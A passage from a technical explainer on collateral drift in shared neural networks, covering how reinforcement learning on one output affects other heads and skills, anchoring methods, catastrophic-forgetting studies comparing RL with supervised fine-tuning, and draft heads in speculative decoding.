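# Keeping the other outputs of a shared network stable while reinforcement learning trains one of them

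## How training one output changes the others

A neural network is a stack of layers that use adjustable weights to turn one list of numbers into another. Many networks produce several kinds of output from the same layers. For example, the layers a language model uses to write text may also be used to estimate how well an answer is going, draft the next few words, or assign a label such as "spam". Developers often improve only one of these outputs by reinforcement learning, in which the network produces an answer, a scorer grades it, and training adjusts the weights to make well-graded answers more likely. Most of those weights are in the shared layers, so the ungraded outputs can change too. This problem is closely related to catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of networks to lose old skills while they learn new ones.

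### Backbone, heads and the reward

The shared layers are called the *backbone*. For each token (a word or a fragment of one), the backbone computes a list of numbers, the *hidden state*, from which every output is computed. A *head* is a small module that turns the hidden state into one kind of output. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual heads. The text head is a linear layer that scores every token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next token. Each score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state. A value head has a similar form but returns a single number at each token, an estimate of the reward still to come.

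In reinforcement learning the model that writes the answers is called the *policy*. Its basic training step is the *policy-gradient update*, which changes the weights $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta \propto \Psi \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy gives answer $a$ to prompt $s$, and the gradient $\nabla_\theta$ is the direction in weight space that raises the logarithm of that probability fastest. $\Psi$ measures how good the answer was, usually relative to an average. A positive $\Psi$ makes the answer more likely and a negative one less likely, and the formula has no term for any other output.

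To limit how far the policy wanders, developers often keep a *reference model*, a frozen copy of the network from before reinforcement learning. They then subtract from the reward a multiple of the *KL divergence* between the two models' output distributions:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

The divergence is zero when the distributions are the same. Suppose the reference model answers "yes" and "no" equally often, and the trained policy answers "yes" 90% of the time. The divergence of the policy from the reference is then 0.37 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. The order matters, because the divergence of the reference from the policy is 0.51 nats. Lambert notes that the penalty has become less common in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks the answer, and that many RLVR codebases switch it off.

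A *non-optimized output* is any output or skill that the reward does not score. Some have their own head, such as a value head or a draft head that proposes several tokens ahead. Others share the text head with the rewarded task and differ only in the prompt. For example, a model that trains on mathematics still has to translate and summarize. A single response can also contain both rewarded and unrewarded parts. *ZeroHero* (2026) trains small language agents in an environment that rewards the consequences of their actions but does not directly supervise the words around those actions.

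Training one output can also change the readings of a probe, a simple classifier that researchers fit to the hidden state to detect some property of the text or of the network's processing. The probe is not part of the network and users don't see it, but its readings depend on the backbone just as a head's do. Here, *collateral drift* means change in any of these non-optimized outputs caused by training another output.

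### The inner-product rule

How much collateral drift should one expect from a single training step? Call the loss that training reduces $L_A$ (for reinforcement learning, the negative of the expected reward) and let $L_B$ be a loss that measures how badly some other output performs. A gradient step of size $\eta$ takes the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta \nabla L_A$. For a small step, a straight-line approximation to $L_B$ gives

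$$\Delta L_B \approx -\eta \, \nabla L_A \cdot \nabla L_B.$$

The dot is an inner product, which multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If the sum is positive, training A also improves B. If it is negative, B gets worse, and if it is zero, B does not change to this order of accuracy. A weight that belongs only to head A has no effect on $L_B$, so it contributes nothing to the sum. Training one of two separate heads therefore affects the other only through the backbone.

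For text, the policy gradient replaces $-\nabla L_A$. A step on answer $a$ to prompt $s$ then changes the log-probability of answer $b$ to an unrelated prompt $s'$ by about $\eta \Psi \, \nabla \log \pi(a \mid s) \cdot \nabla \log \pi(b \mid s')$. The two gradients can overlap even when the prompts are about unrelated subjects.

*Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Streaming Generative and Predictive Learning via Stateful Replay* (2025) expresses the rule using the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which separates their direction from their size. In its experiments, gradients conflicted when the data stream switched between pairs of digits or groups of airlines, but tended not to when the stream was ordered by time.

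Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, tested the rule on five Qwen and LLaMA language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They sorted benchmark questions into those a model answered correctly and those it missed, trained the model on the missed ones, and counted how many correct answers it lost. Among the correctly answered questions whose inner product with the training data was negative, they compared the most negative third with the least negative third. On MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 36.0% of its correct answers in the most negative third and 0.9% in the least negative third. The gap was wide in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark. In the remaining one, a LLaMA model on medical questions, the losses were 12.6% and 11.1%.

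Yang and colleagues' result supports the rule, but they used supervised training on given answers and did not measure reinforcement learning. They also split the inner product into one term per weight. For the same Qwen model on MMLU, the helpful terms summed to +710 and the harmful ones to −1,242, so the helpful terms offset more than half of the harmful ones and left a total of −532. Roughly half the weights moved in a direction that protected the old answers.

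The rule holds for one small step of plain gradient descent, but real training departs from it. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) includes the next term in the expansion of the old loss, which depends on how sharply that loss curves along the step. This term grows with the square of the learning rate, so a large step can raise the old loss more than the inner product alone predicts.

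The inner product should use the step the optimizer actually takes, because Adam, the usual choice for language models, steps along a running average of past gradients. Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson (2026), in *A Step Towards Forgetting*, trained three small language models to classify sentiment and then to classify news topics. They tracked *leakage*, the part of the old task's loss that rises when probability moves outside the set of old answers. In all 13 runs that they reconstructed update by update, past gradients pushed leakage up and the current gradient pushed it down. In one Qwen run, past gradients contributed 11.2 nats and the current gradient −2.7, compared with a measured rise of 10.5. In one Pythia run, the inner-product predictions for each step added up to a fall of 0.46 nats, but leakage rose by 0.14.

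*Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* (2026) similarly tests a related formula, which predicts how the final weights differ when two tasks swap places in training. For one small step on each task, the measured difference was between 0.99 and 1.00 times the prediction. The paper leaves it as an open empirical question whether such a quantity is informative over hundreds of noisy steps. The same caution seems right for the inner-product rule, which explains where collateral drift comes from but is a poor way to forecast how much a long run will produce.

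### A network with two heads

Suppose the hidden state is (1, 1). The rewarded head has weights (1, 0.5), so its output is 1.5. Another head has weights (0, 1), so its output is 1. For simplicity, assume training changes the hidden state directly. In a real network, it changes the backbone's weights, which changes the hidden state.

The rewarded output rises fastest along its head's own weight vector. A step of 0.2 along that vector moves the state by (0.2, 0.1). The inner product of the two heads' weight vectors is 0.5, so the rule gives a change of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 in the other output, which is exact because the heads are linear. An anchor that removes this change deletes the step's second coordinate, the only one that affects the other output, and leaves a move of (0.2, 0).

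| | Hidden state | Rewarded output | Other output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | (1, 1) | 1.5 | 1 |
| After the step, no anchor | (1.2, 1.1) | 1.75 | 1.1 |
| After the step, with the anchor | (1.2, 1) | 1.7 | 1 |

The anchor keeps the other output steady, but the hidden state still changes, so the output of a probe with weights (1, 0) would still rise from 1 to 1.2. The anchor also reduces the rewarded output's gain from 0.25 to 0.20.

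Many anchors are penalties, which hold the other output less exactly than this. Suppose the penalty is half the squared distance between the other output and 1, multiplied by a weight of 5. At the start the distance is zero, so the penalty's gradient is also zero and the first step moves the output to 1.1. There the penalty's gradient is 0.5, which exactly cancels the reward's pull on that coordinate, and the output stays at 1.1. A weight of 50, with smaller steps, would hold it at 1.01. A KL penalty also limits drift only after it has begun, because its gradient is zero while the policy still matches the reference model.

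### Harm in both directions

In the example, the other head's output changed even though its weights did not. Freezing a head therefore doesn't protect its output while the backbone is still training. To keep that output stable, training must either preserve the backbone directions the head uses or keep updating the head as the backbone changes.

An anchor that keeps another output stable can reduce the reward if its gradient enters the shared backbone. The inner product of two gradients is the same in either order, so if a step for the reward damages another output, a step for that output damages the reward.

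An, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Wiring Matters*, measured a strong case of this in robot control. Their network takes camera images and a written instruction and produces arm movements. They added a head that predicts where the gripper will next touch something, which should be useful information. Average success on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks, was 93.1% without the extra head and fell to 85.5% when the head's loss could change the backbone. On LIBERO's goal-conditioned tasks, it fell to 62%. They then *detached* the head with a stop-gradient, so that it still read the hidden state but its loss changed only its own weights. With the head detached and a learned link feeding its features back into the controller, average success rose to 96.2%.

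The robot learned by imitating demonstrations, so this is evidence about shared backbones in general, not reinforcement learning in particular. Detaching the extra head stops its loss from changing the backbone, but the main objective still changes the backbone features that the head takes as input.

In *ZeroHero*, a KL term keeps the agent's language close to that of a frozen earlier policy during reinforcement learning. At intervals, a separate phase repairs the language by training the agent again on expert responses. During that phase, another term keeps the agent's action predictions close to those of a copy made just before the phase began. Without this second term, the repair could undo what the agent had learned about acting.

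### Catastrophic forgetting and the families of anchor

Catastrophic forgetting is the abrupt, severe loss of earlier learning when a network trains on something new. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989, and Roger Ratcliff in 1990, in work on neural networks as models of human memory. It is an extreme form of the stability–plasticity dilemma, the conflict between changing enough to learn and staying stable enough to remember. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) doubt that the two always conflict. They argue that a network with enough spare capacity can fit new data without changing its predictions on old data, provided that the training objective rewards keeping those predictions the same.

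Papers define forgetting differently, which affects what counts as damage. *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* defines it as the rise in the old task's loss on test data. Marek and colleagues define it as a change in the model's outputs on prior data, which is closer to collateral drift and includes harmless changes. A model can forget by one definition and not by the other. In two of the 18 runs that Ruscio and colleagues trained, the model put less probability on the old answers, but the old task's total loss still improved because the model had become better at telling those answers apart.

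Reinforcement learning can cause drastic forgetting. In *CFA*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a three-layer network to classify pictures of clothing, then trained it on a second task built from handwritten digits. For the second task they used GRPO, a policy-gradient algorithm that scores each sampled answer against others for the same input. The network reached nearly perfect accuracy on the digits, but its accuracy on clothing fell from 88.7% to 16.7%, where guessing would give 10%. This shows that the effect exists, but the network was too small and the tasks too different to indicate how large the effect would be in a large language model.

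An *anchor* is any training term or constraint that holds a non-optimized output near a chosen target or near its earlier behaviour. The main families are these:

- A supervised loss on another head trains that head toward known correct answers while the reward trains the text.
- A KL penalty charges the policy for moving its output distribution away from the reference model's.
- Replay mixes earlier or self-generated data into the new run, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT when it added the pretraining loss to the reinforcement-learning objective.
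- A parameter penalty, such as elastic weight consolidation (2017), charges for changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks.
- Gradient projection deletes the part of each step that would alter old outputs, which is what the anchor in the two-head example did.
- A random-token anchor compares the current model with the reference model on meaningless sequences of tokens.

Most of these methods need *anchor inputs*, the inputs on which the training run computes the anchor. Kumar and colleagues, who introduced the random-token method, find that random tokens are enough to protect skills far from the rewarded task, so the anchor inputs don't have to resemble those skills. For skills close to the rewarded task, they prove that the content of the anchor inputs matters.

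## What reinforcement learning damages outside its own task

Researchers disagree about whether developers can ignore the damage that reinforcement learning does to a model's other skills when no anchor protects them. Some experiments find almost no loss, and others find individual skills falling by half or more. Most of these experiments compare reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce given answers, and find that SFT usually does more harm.

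### Evidence that the damage is small

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen language model on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter robot controller to pick up a can in simulation. Their reinforcement learning used GRPO with a binary reward for success and no KL penalty. To measure forgetting, they tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks and the robot on opening and closing drawers.

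The amount of forgetting depends on settings such as the learning rate, so one study trained dozens of models with reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It then compared the best trade-offs each method reached between learning the new task and keeping old skills. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the new task while scores on the old benchmarks barely changed. SFT reached similar accuracy but lost old skills. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even small gains from SFT came with large drops on the old benchmarks.

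Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting under either method. The best one was the KL divergence of the base model from the trained model, averaged over prompts $x$ from the new task $\tau$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \tau}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right].$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the base model and $\pi$ is the trained model. The measure is convenient because it needs no data from the old tasks, and a large model has too many of those to list.

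The most thorough test used a three-layer network that classified clothing and handwritten digits. In the new task, ParityMNIST, any digit of the right parity counts as correct, so "4" is a correct answer to a picture of an 8. When forgetting of the clothing task was plotted against the divergence, runs of SFT and reinforcement learning fell on the same curve. A quadratic fit explained 96% of the variation (an R² of 0.96), and the same kind of fit reached 0.71 in the language models. Other measures predicted forgetting less well in the small network, with an R² of 0.34 for the total size of the weight changes and 0.52 to 0.55 for changes in hidden activations.

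This correlation could arise because longer training increases both divergence and forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore changed the divergence directly, by calculating which perfectly accurate labels were closest to the base model's own answers and training the network on them with SFT. This "oracle" SFT caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. SFT on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning also matched that network's trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting. So in this setting, forgetting depends more on the answers a network learns to give than on the algorithm used to train it.

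The result is weaker as a general law. All the small-network runs trained on the same new task, so they can't show that the same divergence on a different task would cause the same forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues also have no mechanism to explain why a larger shift on the new task should disturb the old ones.

### Why a model's own answers may protect its skills

Reinforcement learning is usually *on-policy*, meaning the model trains on answers it has just produced. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) typically uses answers from people or another model. Suppose a network is shown a picture of an 8, and any even digit counts as correct. It answers "8" with probability 0.3, "4" with probability 0.1, and an odd digit the rest of the time. If training keeps only the correct answers and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1, "8" gets 0.75 and "4" gets 0.25.

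No other fully correct distribution is closer to the original. Let $p$ be the original distribution, $P$ the total probability it gives to correct answers, and $p_c$ the rescaled version. For any distribution $q$ that gives only correct answers,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p_c) + \log\frac{1}{P}.$$

The last term is fixed, and the term before it is zero only when $q$ equals $p_c$. In the example, the minimum is 0.92 nats. SFT with "4" as the label every time would move the network 2.30 nats away, although those labels are just as correct.

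Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy-gradient training converges to the closest fully correct policy, under assumptions that neural networks don't generally meet. The theorem also uses the opposite order of the divergence from the one that best predicted forgetting. That may not matter much, since the theorem's order predicted forgetting nearly as well in the small network (R² of 0.93).

Their chemistry experiment supports the view that training on self-generated answers reduces forgetting. Reinforcement learning also differs from SFT by making wrong answers less likely, but an on-policy method that ignored wrong answers retained old skills about as well as GRPO. A method that learned from another model's wrong answers forgot about as much as SFT.

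Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached a similar conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on one of three tasks and tested it on the other two, along with competition mathematics and two safety datasets. The table gives their results for the larger models in percentage points. "Drop" is the average fall in performance on the tasks the model was not trained on, and a negative drop is an improvement.

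| Model | Trained task | SFT gain | SFT drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B | General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B | Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B | Following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B | General knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
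| Qwen 7B | Arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

In most of Chen and colleagues' comparisons, removing GRPO's KL term made little difference. Models trained with REINFORCE, an older and simpler policy-gradient algorithm, learned less than those trained with GRPO but also forgot little. They therefore attribute the low forgetting to the on-policy data.

This is a little surprising, because the objective in reinforcement learning seems likely to cause forgetting. Up to a constant, SFT minimizes the divergence of the target answers from the policy. That divergence is large when the policy gives almost no probability to answers the target contains, so SFT spreads the policy out to cover the target. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimizes the divergence in the other order, which is large when the policy gives probability to answers the target lacks. The policy can therefore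 concentrate on one group of good answers and abandon the rest.

Chen and colleagues examined the puzzle with a policy that is just a probability distribution over one number. One bell curve represents old knowledge, and a second curve some distance away represents the new task. The policy starts on the old curve, and they measured forgetting as the loss of overlap with that curve, on a scale from 0 to 1.

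When the policy was a single bell curve, it had to move away from the old task to reach the new one. By the time it had gained 0.9 of overlap with the new task, it had lost 0.64 of the old overlap under the SFT objective and 0.70 under the reinforcement-learning objective. In a second test, the policy had two bell curves, one already covering the old knowledge and one free to move. The SFT objective stretched the free curve toward the new task, then took probability from the old curve to cover the rest, which reduced the old overlap by 0.12. The reinforcement-learning objective moved the free curve to the new task and left the old curve largely intact. The paper argues that a language model has many groups of answers, comparable to these curves, and so behaves more like the two-curve policy.

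The analogy leaves out the network's shared layers. In the two-curve policy, old and new knowledge each have their own position and width, and the only parameter they share is the one that divides probability between them. In a network with shared layers, a step that changes the new answers can also change the old ones, as the inner-product rule describes. The argument explains why reinforcement learning need not take probability away from old answers, but it can't show that those answers will stay the same when weights are shared.

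One of their own results is also hard to reconcile with the KL explanation. They trained some models by SFT on correct answers sampled from the initial model. By the identity above, those answers come from the fully correct distribution closest to the initial model, so this training should cause very little forgetting. It caused much more than GRPO did for a similar gain. Perhaps repeated training on a finite sample pushed the models well past the distribution the sample came from. Drawing fresh samples at the start of each pass through the data removed most of the forgetting. Chen and colleagues also report that the link between KL divergence and forgetting does not always hold in their experiments.

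### Recent visual tasks and larger losses

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* that earlier tests were too easy. For example, Lai and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads images and text, on datasets released two to seven years before the model. If its pretraining data already included similar material, the model would need to change little to learn those tasks.

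Luo and colleagues built a benchmark called MRCL (Multimodal Reasoning Continual Learning) from datasets released between May and October 2025. They favored tasks on which an untrained Qwen3-VL model scored poorly and gave the correct answers low probability. Models learn five tasks one after another, covering medical images, routes through a grid, geometry, visual puzzles and financial charts.

The training methods were GRPO without a KL penalty, SFT, and GSPO, a relative of GRPO that computes its policy ratios for whole answers instead of single tokens. On the 4-billion-parameter model, GSPO's average accuracy on the five tasks fell from 70.1%, measured just after training on each task, to 55.9% at the end of the sequence. GRPO's average fell from 59.3% to 48.5%, and SFT's fell from 62.8% to 40.3%.

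They also tested skills from before the sequence, using eleven outside benchmarks. The averages fell at every model size:

| Qwen3-VL size | Before training | After GRPO | After GSPO | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 50.1 | 43.9 | 46.2 | 35.0 |
| 4 billion | 59.5 | 53.1 | 50.9 | 44.9 |
| 8 billion | 59.7 | 55.0 | 53.7 | 51.0 |

SFT still does the most damage on average, but GRPO and GSPO can damage a particular skill more. On DocVQA, a test of questions about scanned documents, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 68.2% before training, 66.1% after SFT, 43.3% after GRPO and 40.0% after GSPO. GRPO raised the same model's score on MathVista, a test of mathematics with pictures, from 50.8% to 66.2%.

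Several features of the experiment complicate the comparison. The models trained on five tasks in a row, which gave their weights more time to change than one task would. The two smaller models trained for 2,700 steps in total. Every reinforcement-learning run used weight decay, which pulls weights toward zero and could weaken old skills. SFT trained the model on answers without reasoning, while reinforcement learning prompted it to reason step by step, so some of SFT's extra loss may come from teaching the model to skip its reasoning.

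Kumar and colleagues removed the first complication by training on one MRCL task at a time, for 600 steps, and still found large losses. After GRPO training on the medical task, the 2-billion-parameter model's score on CountBenchQA, which asks how many objects are in a picture, fell from 82.5% to 26.9%. This relative loss of 67% was the largest among their GRPO runs. Weight decay did not cause it, because the run used none. A run with weight decay lost 31% on its worst benchmark.

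Other model families showed the same problem. After GSPO training on the medical task, InternVL3.5-1B lost 43% on its worst benchmark and Gemma 4 E2B lost 48%. With GRPO, the losses were 57% for InternVL and 13% for Gemma, so neither algorithm was reliably safer.

### An average that hides a collapse

In the run with the 67% loss, all ten benchmarks fell, by about 36% on average, and anyone checking the average would have noticed. Other runs are more deceptive, because gains on some benchmarks cancel losses on others. Kumar and colleagues propose the *worst-k curve* to expose them. For each benchmark $b$, they calculate the relative change in score,

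$$\Delta_b = \frac{s_b^{\text{after}} - s_b^{\text{before}}}{s_b^{\text{before}}},$$

sort the changes from lowest to highest, and average the lowest $k$ of them:

$$\Delta_k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \Delta_{(j)}.$$

At $k = 1$ the curve gives the worst single loss, and at the largest $k$ it gives the ordinary average. The table shows this calculation for the 2-billion-parameter model after GRPO training with weight decay on the navigation task.

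| Benchmark | Before | After | Change | Worst-k average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CountBenchQA (counting objects) | 82.5 | 49.1 | −40.5% | −40.5% |
| DocVQA (documents) | 68.6 | 59.4 | −13.4% | −26.9% |
| RealWorldQA (everyday scenes) | 58.4 | 52.5 | −10.1% | −21.3% |
| CharXiv (describing charts) | 60.8 | 57.4 | −5.6% | −17.4% |
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 48.4 | 48.7 | +0.6% | −13.8% |
| CharXiv (reasoning about charts) | 28.0 | 28.8 | +2.9% | −11.0% |
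| MathVerse (mathematics) | 37.4 | 42.7 | +14.2% | −7.4% |
| MathVista (mathematics) | 56.0 | 64.2 | +14.6% | −4.7% |
| MathVision (mathematics) | 21.1 | 24.3 | +15.2% | −2.5% |
| MMStar (general visual questions) | 46.7 | 59.0 | +26.3% | +0.4% |

The average change is +0.4%, although the model's counting score fell by 33 points, or two-fifths. The average hides this loss partly because averaging percentages gives extra weight to gains on benchmarks with low starting scores. The plain average of the ten scores falls from 50.8 to 48.6, but that modest decline still doesn't show how much the model lost on counting.

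Averaging the scores over three random seeds still gave a worst loss of 41%. Among the 68 runs that learned their task well enough for comparison, including runs with anchors, 20 had an average change better than −5% but lost more than 20% on at least one benchmark. CountBenchQA was the worst benchmark in only about a third of the runs, so a developer could not have protected these models by watching that test alone.

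The first point of the worst-k curve is the lowest of ten noisy measurements, so it would tend to be negative even for a model that had not changed. For the untrained 2-billion-parameter model, the standard errors range from about 2% to 10% of each score. A worst loss of 5% is therefore weak evidence of forgetting, but noise this large can't plausibly explain a loss of 40%.

### Possible reasons for the disagreement

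Shenfeld and colleagues combined their old benchmarks into one score for each model, and Chen and colleagues reported average drops. Both methods could hide a collapse on a single benchmark. Kumar and colleagues also trained four small text-only models and reported each one's worst benchmark, which would reveal such a collapse. For a Qwen model trained to multiply numbers, the tests included all six benchmarks from *RL's Razor*. Its worst loss was 2.4% after 1,920 steps and 0.9% after 5,376. Across all four models, the worst loss was 7.2%, on grade-school mathematics after training on medical terminology. A Qwen model trained on mathematics problems also refused 98.3% of harmful requests, the same share as before training. The choice of metric can hide damage, but it doesn't explain the small losses in these text models.

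The studies also chose their runs differently. Shenfeld and colleagues searched many settings for the best balance of learning and retention, which estimates how little a model can forget under reinforcement learning. Kumar and colleagues chose settings by accuracy on the new task alone, which is closer to what happens when a developer tunes only for the reward. This difference probably explains some of the disagreement, but it can't explain the gap between text and vision within Kumar and colleagues' experiments.

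Model type fits that gap better, but with exceptions in both directions. The robot controller in *RL's Razor* takes images as input and retained its other skills, although these were tested on drawers in the same simulator, a much narrower test than ten varied benchmarks. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL trained on navigation lost only 1.2% on its worst benchmark. In the other direction, Kumar and colleagues trained a text model on arithmetic with swapped operator meanings, and its score on ordinary mathematics problems fell from 25.5% to 13.8%. That task was built to contradict what the model already knew, so the result shows that a text model can forget badly when the reward conflicts directly with an old skill.

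Luo and colleagues favor task novelty as the explanation, and the two experiments with small networks weakly support it. Shenfeld and colleagues pretrained their network on both clothing and digit parity, and found that reinforcement learning preserved its skill with clothing better than SFT did. Kumar and colleagues pretrained theirs only on clothing. It began the parity task at 52.4% accuracy, close to guessing, and GRPO then destroyed most of its skill with clothing. The experiments may differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

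The larger models allow a more direct test. The table shows the worst benchmark change after GRPO with weight decay. The number in brackets is how many percentage points above guessing the model scored on the new task before training.

| Trained task | 2 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | −40.5% (3.5) | −1.2% (27.6) | −15.0% (28.7) |
| Medical images | −31.4% (26.9) | −25.0% (27.3) | −8.1% (21.6) |
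| Visual puzzles | −24.8% (1.3) | −25.8% (5.0) | −28.5% (6.3) |

Models with almost no initial skill always lost about a quarter or more of their score on at least one benchmark. But the two smaller models started well above chance on medical images and lost as much. Kumar and colleagues report a correlation of 0.395 between initial skill and retention, while the numbers in this table give about 0.56. Neither is significant at the usual 5% level, which requires a correlation above roughly 0.67 with nine cases.

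Kumar and colleagues suggest an explanation for the medical results: a model can memorize the answers to those questions without reasoning about the images. SFT reached at least 95% accuracy on the medical questions at every model size, compared with 4% to 58% on navigation. Their explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and it needs a test on new tasks. Low initial skill is not enough by itself to cause damage, because the Llama model that gained 60.4 points on arithmetic puzzles must have started below 40%, and its other skills did not decline on average. Novelty probably contributes, but these experiments can't separate its effect from that of memorization or conflict with old skills.

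Some of the measured losses may also reflect changes in how a model answers. After GSPO training on navigation, the 2-billion-parameter model's score on ScreenSpot, which tests whether it can locate items on a screen, fell from 76.3% to 54.1%. The model had started to reason step by step when the prompt called for a direct answer, and it reached the length limit on 22% of the questions. A longer limit might have recovered part of the loss.

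The counting failures look more like real damage. Kumar and colleagues read the answers from the run with the 67% loss and found that the reasoning was still fluent and well organized but no longer matched the picture. The model counted objects that were not there, jumped to an answer, or stopped checking its count.

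## Draft heads during reinforcement learning: frozen, joint and detached training

The skills that the visual models lost all used the text head. A draft head is a separate output with its own weights, and its collateral drift is easier to measure because the software counts how many of the head's guesses the model accepts whenever the head helps generate text. Developers can also train the draft head with a supervised loss while the reward trains the text output, so draft heads provide good evidence of how a second loss affects a shared backbone.

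### Drafting, verification and acceptance length

A language model normally runs its backbone once for every token it writes. In *speculative decoding*, a draft head proposes the next $K$ tokens using little compute, and the backbone checks them all in a single pass. The head is often one transformer layer applied repeatedly. *Improving Tail-Augmented Speculative Drafting with Hidden State Mixing and Gradient Detach* (2026) describes how the first drafting step combines the backbone's hidden state at one position with the embedding of the following token (the list of numbers that represents it) to predict the token after that. Each later step uses the previous step's output in place of the backbone's hidden state.

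He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GrowMTP*, describe the usual checking rule. If the head drafts token $d$ with probability $q(d)$ and the backbone gives it probability $p(d)$, the software accepts the token with probability $\min(1, p(d)/q(d))$. Averaged over the tokens the head might draft, the chance of acceptance is

$$\alpha = \sum_d \min\big(p(d), q(d)\big).$$

Suppose the backbone gives two candidate tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, while the head gives each 0.5. Then $\alpha$ is 0.6. At the first rejection, the software discards the rest of the draft and samples a replacement from a corrected distribution. This correction gives the text exactly the same distribution as it would have without drafting, so a poor draft head only slows generation.

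The *acceptance length* is the average number of tokens gained per drafting cycle. It ranges from 1 to $K+1$, because every cycle adds one token from the backbone. With three drafted tokens and the same $\alpha$ at each position, it equals $1 + \alpha + \alpha^2 + \alpha^3$, which is 2.95 when $\alpha$ is 0.8 and 2.18 when $\alpha$ is 0.6.

Generation speed matters in reinforcement learning because *rollouts*, the answers the policy generates for scoring, typically take 70% to 90% of the time in each training step. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that drafting five tokens at a time made rollouts 1.46 times as fast during RLVR.

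### Frozen heads and a moving policy

The simplest option is to freeze the draft head's weights during reinforcement learning. The head then keeps predicting roughly what the old policy would have generated, so its predictions match the current policy less well as the policy's probabilities and the hidden states change.

If the head's draft distribution stays the same, the acceptance rate $\alpha$ in a given context can fall by no more than the total variation distance between the old and new policies, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their token probabilities. He et al. use this bound for single updates, but it also holds over a whole run. Their policies stayed within a KL divergence of 0.007 nats per token from the initial model, which by Pinsker's inequality keeps the average total variation distance below about 0.06.

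A policy that moves so little may not need a new draft head. In one comparison, He and colleagues trained a head on rollouts from the initial Qwen3-4B model, froze it, and ran 500 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics. The frozen head's acceptance length was 2.92, against 2.91 for a head trained throughout the run. The run included a KL penalty, which may have helped keep the policy close to its starting point.

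Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MTP-RL*, found more problems with frozen heads when they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics with GRPO, drafting three tokens at a time. As the policy changed, its KL divergence from the frozen head grew and the acceptance length declined. Their term for this, "acceptance collapse", overstates the damage. The frozen head's reported acceptance length was 2.32, compared with 2.24 at the first step of reinforcement learning, so acceptance probably rose before it fell. Rollouts with the frozen head were still 1.38 times as fast as those without drafting.

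### Cross-entropy sent into the backbone

A developer can instead keep training the head as in pretraining. The usual loss is *cross-entropy*, the negative logarithm of the probability the head assigned to each token the policy wrote. In *joint training*, the gradient of this loss updates the backbone as well as the head.

Joint training works well during pretraining. In *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), adding the draft loss to a model with 8 billion active parameters improved its benchmark scores by about 2.4% on average. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports that freezing the main model produced worse draft modules than training both together. The two losses have similar aims at that stage, since both reward predicting upcoming text.

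During reinforcement learning, the same loss can do severe damage. In *Joint Training of Multi-Token Prediction in Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Coefficient Calibration*, Wang, Chai and colleagues (2026) trained MiMo-7B-RL (7 billion parameters) and GLM-4.5-Air (106 billion) on mathematics problems for 200 steps. They trained with GSPO and with DAPO, a modified form of GRPO. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on six mathematics benchmarks.

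| Treatment of the draft head | MiMo, DAPO | MiMo, GSPO | GLM-4.5-Air, DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detached | 58.9 | 57.8 | 65.9 |
| Joint, cross-entropy | 47.7 | 41.0 | 54.8 |
| Joint, policy loss | 57.4 | 56.2 | 64.4 |
| Joint, adaptive coefficient | 61.7 | 60.1 | 67.6 |

The figure of 41.0 is the average of the paper's six scores, but the paper prints the average as 50.0. Joint cross-entropy training scored 11 to 17 points lower than detaching the head, although the cross-entropy loss had a weight of only 0.1.

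He and colleagues saw a complete failure with Qwen3.5-4B-Base. They ran 200 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics and, separately, on programming, with three drafted tokens per cycle. In the table, mathematics accuracy is the average over three competition benchmarks, and programming accuracy is the share of LiveCodeBench problems the model solved at least once in four attempts.

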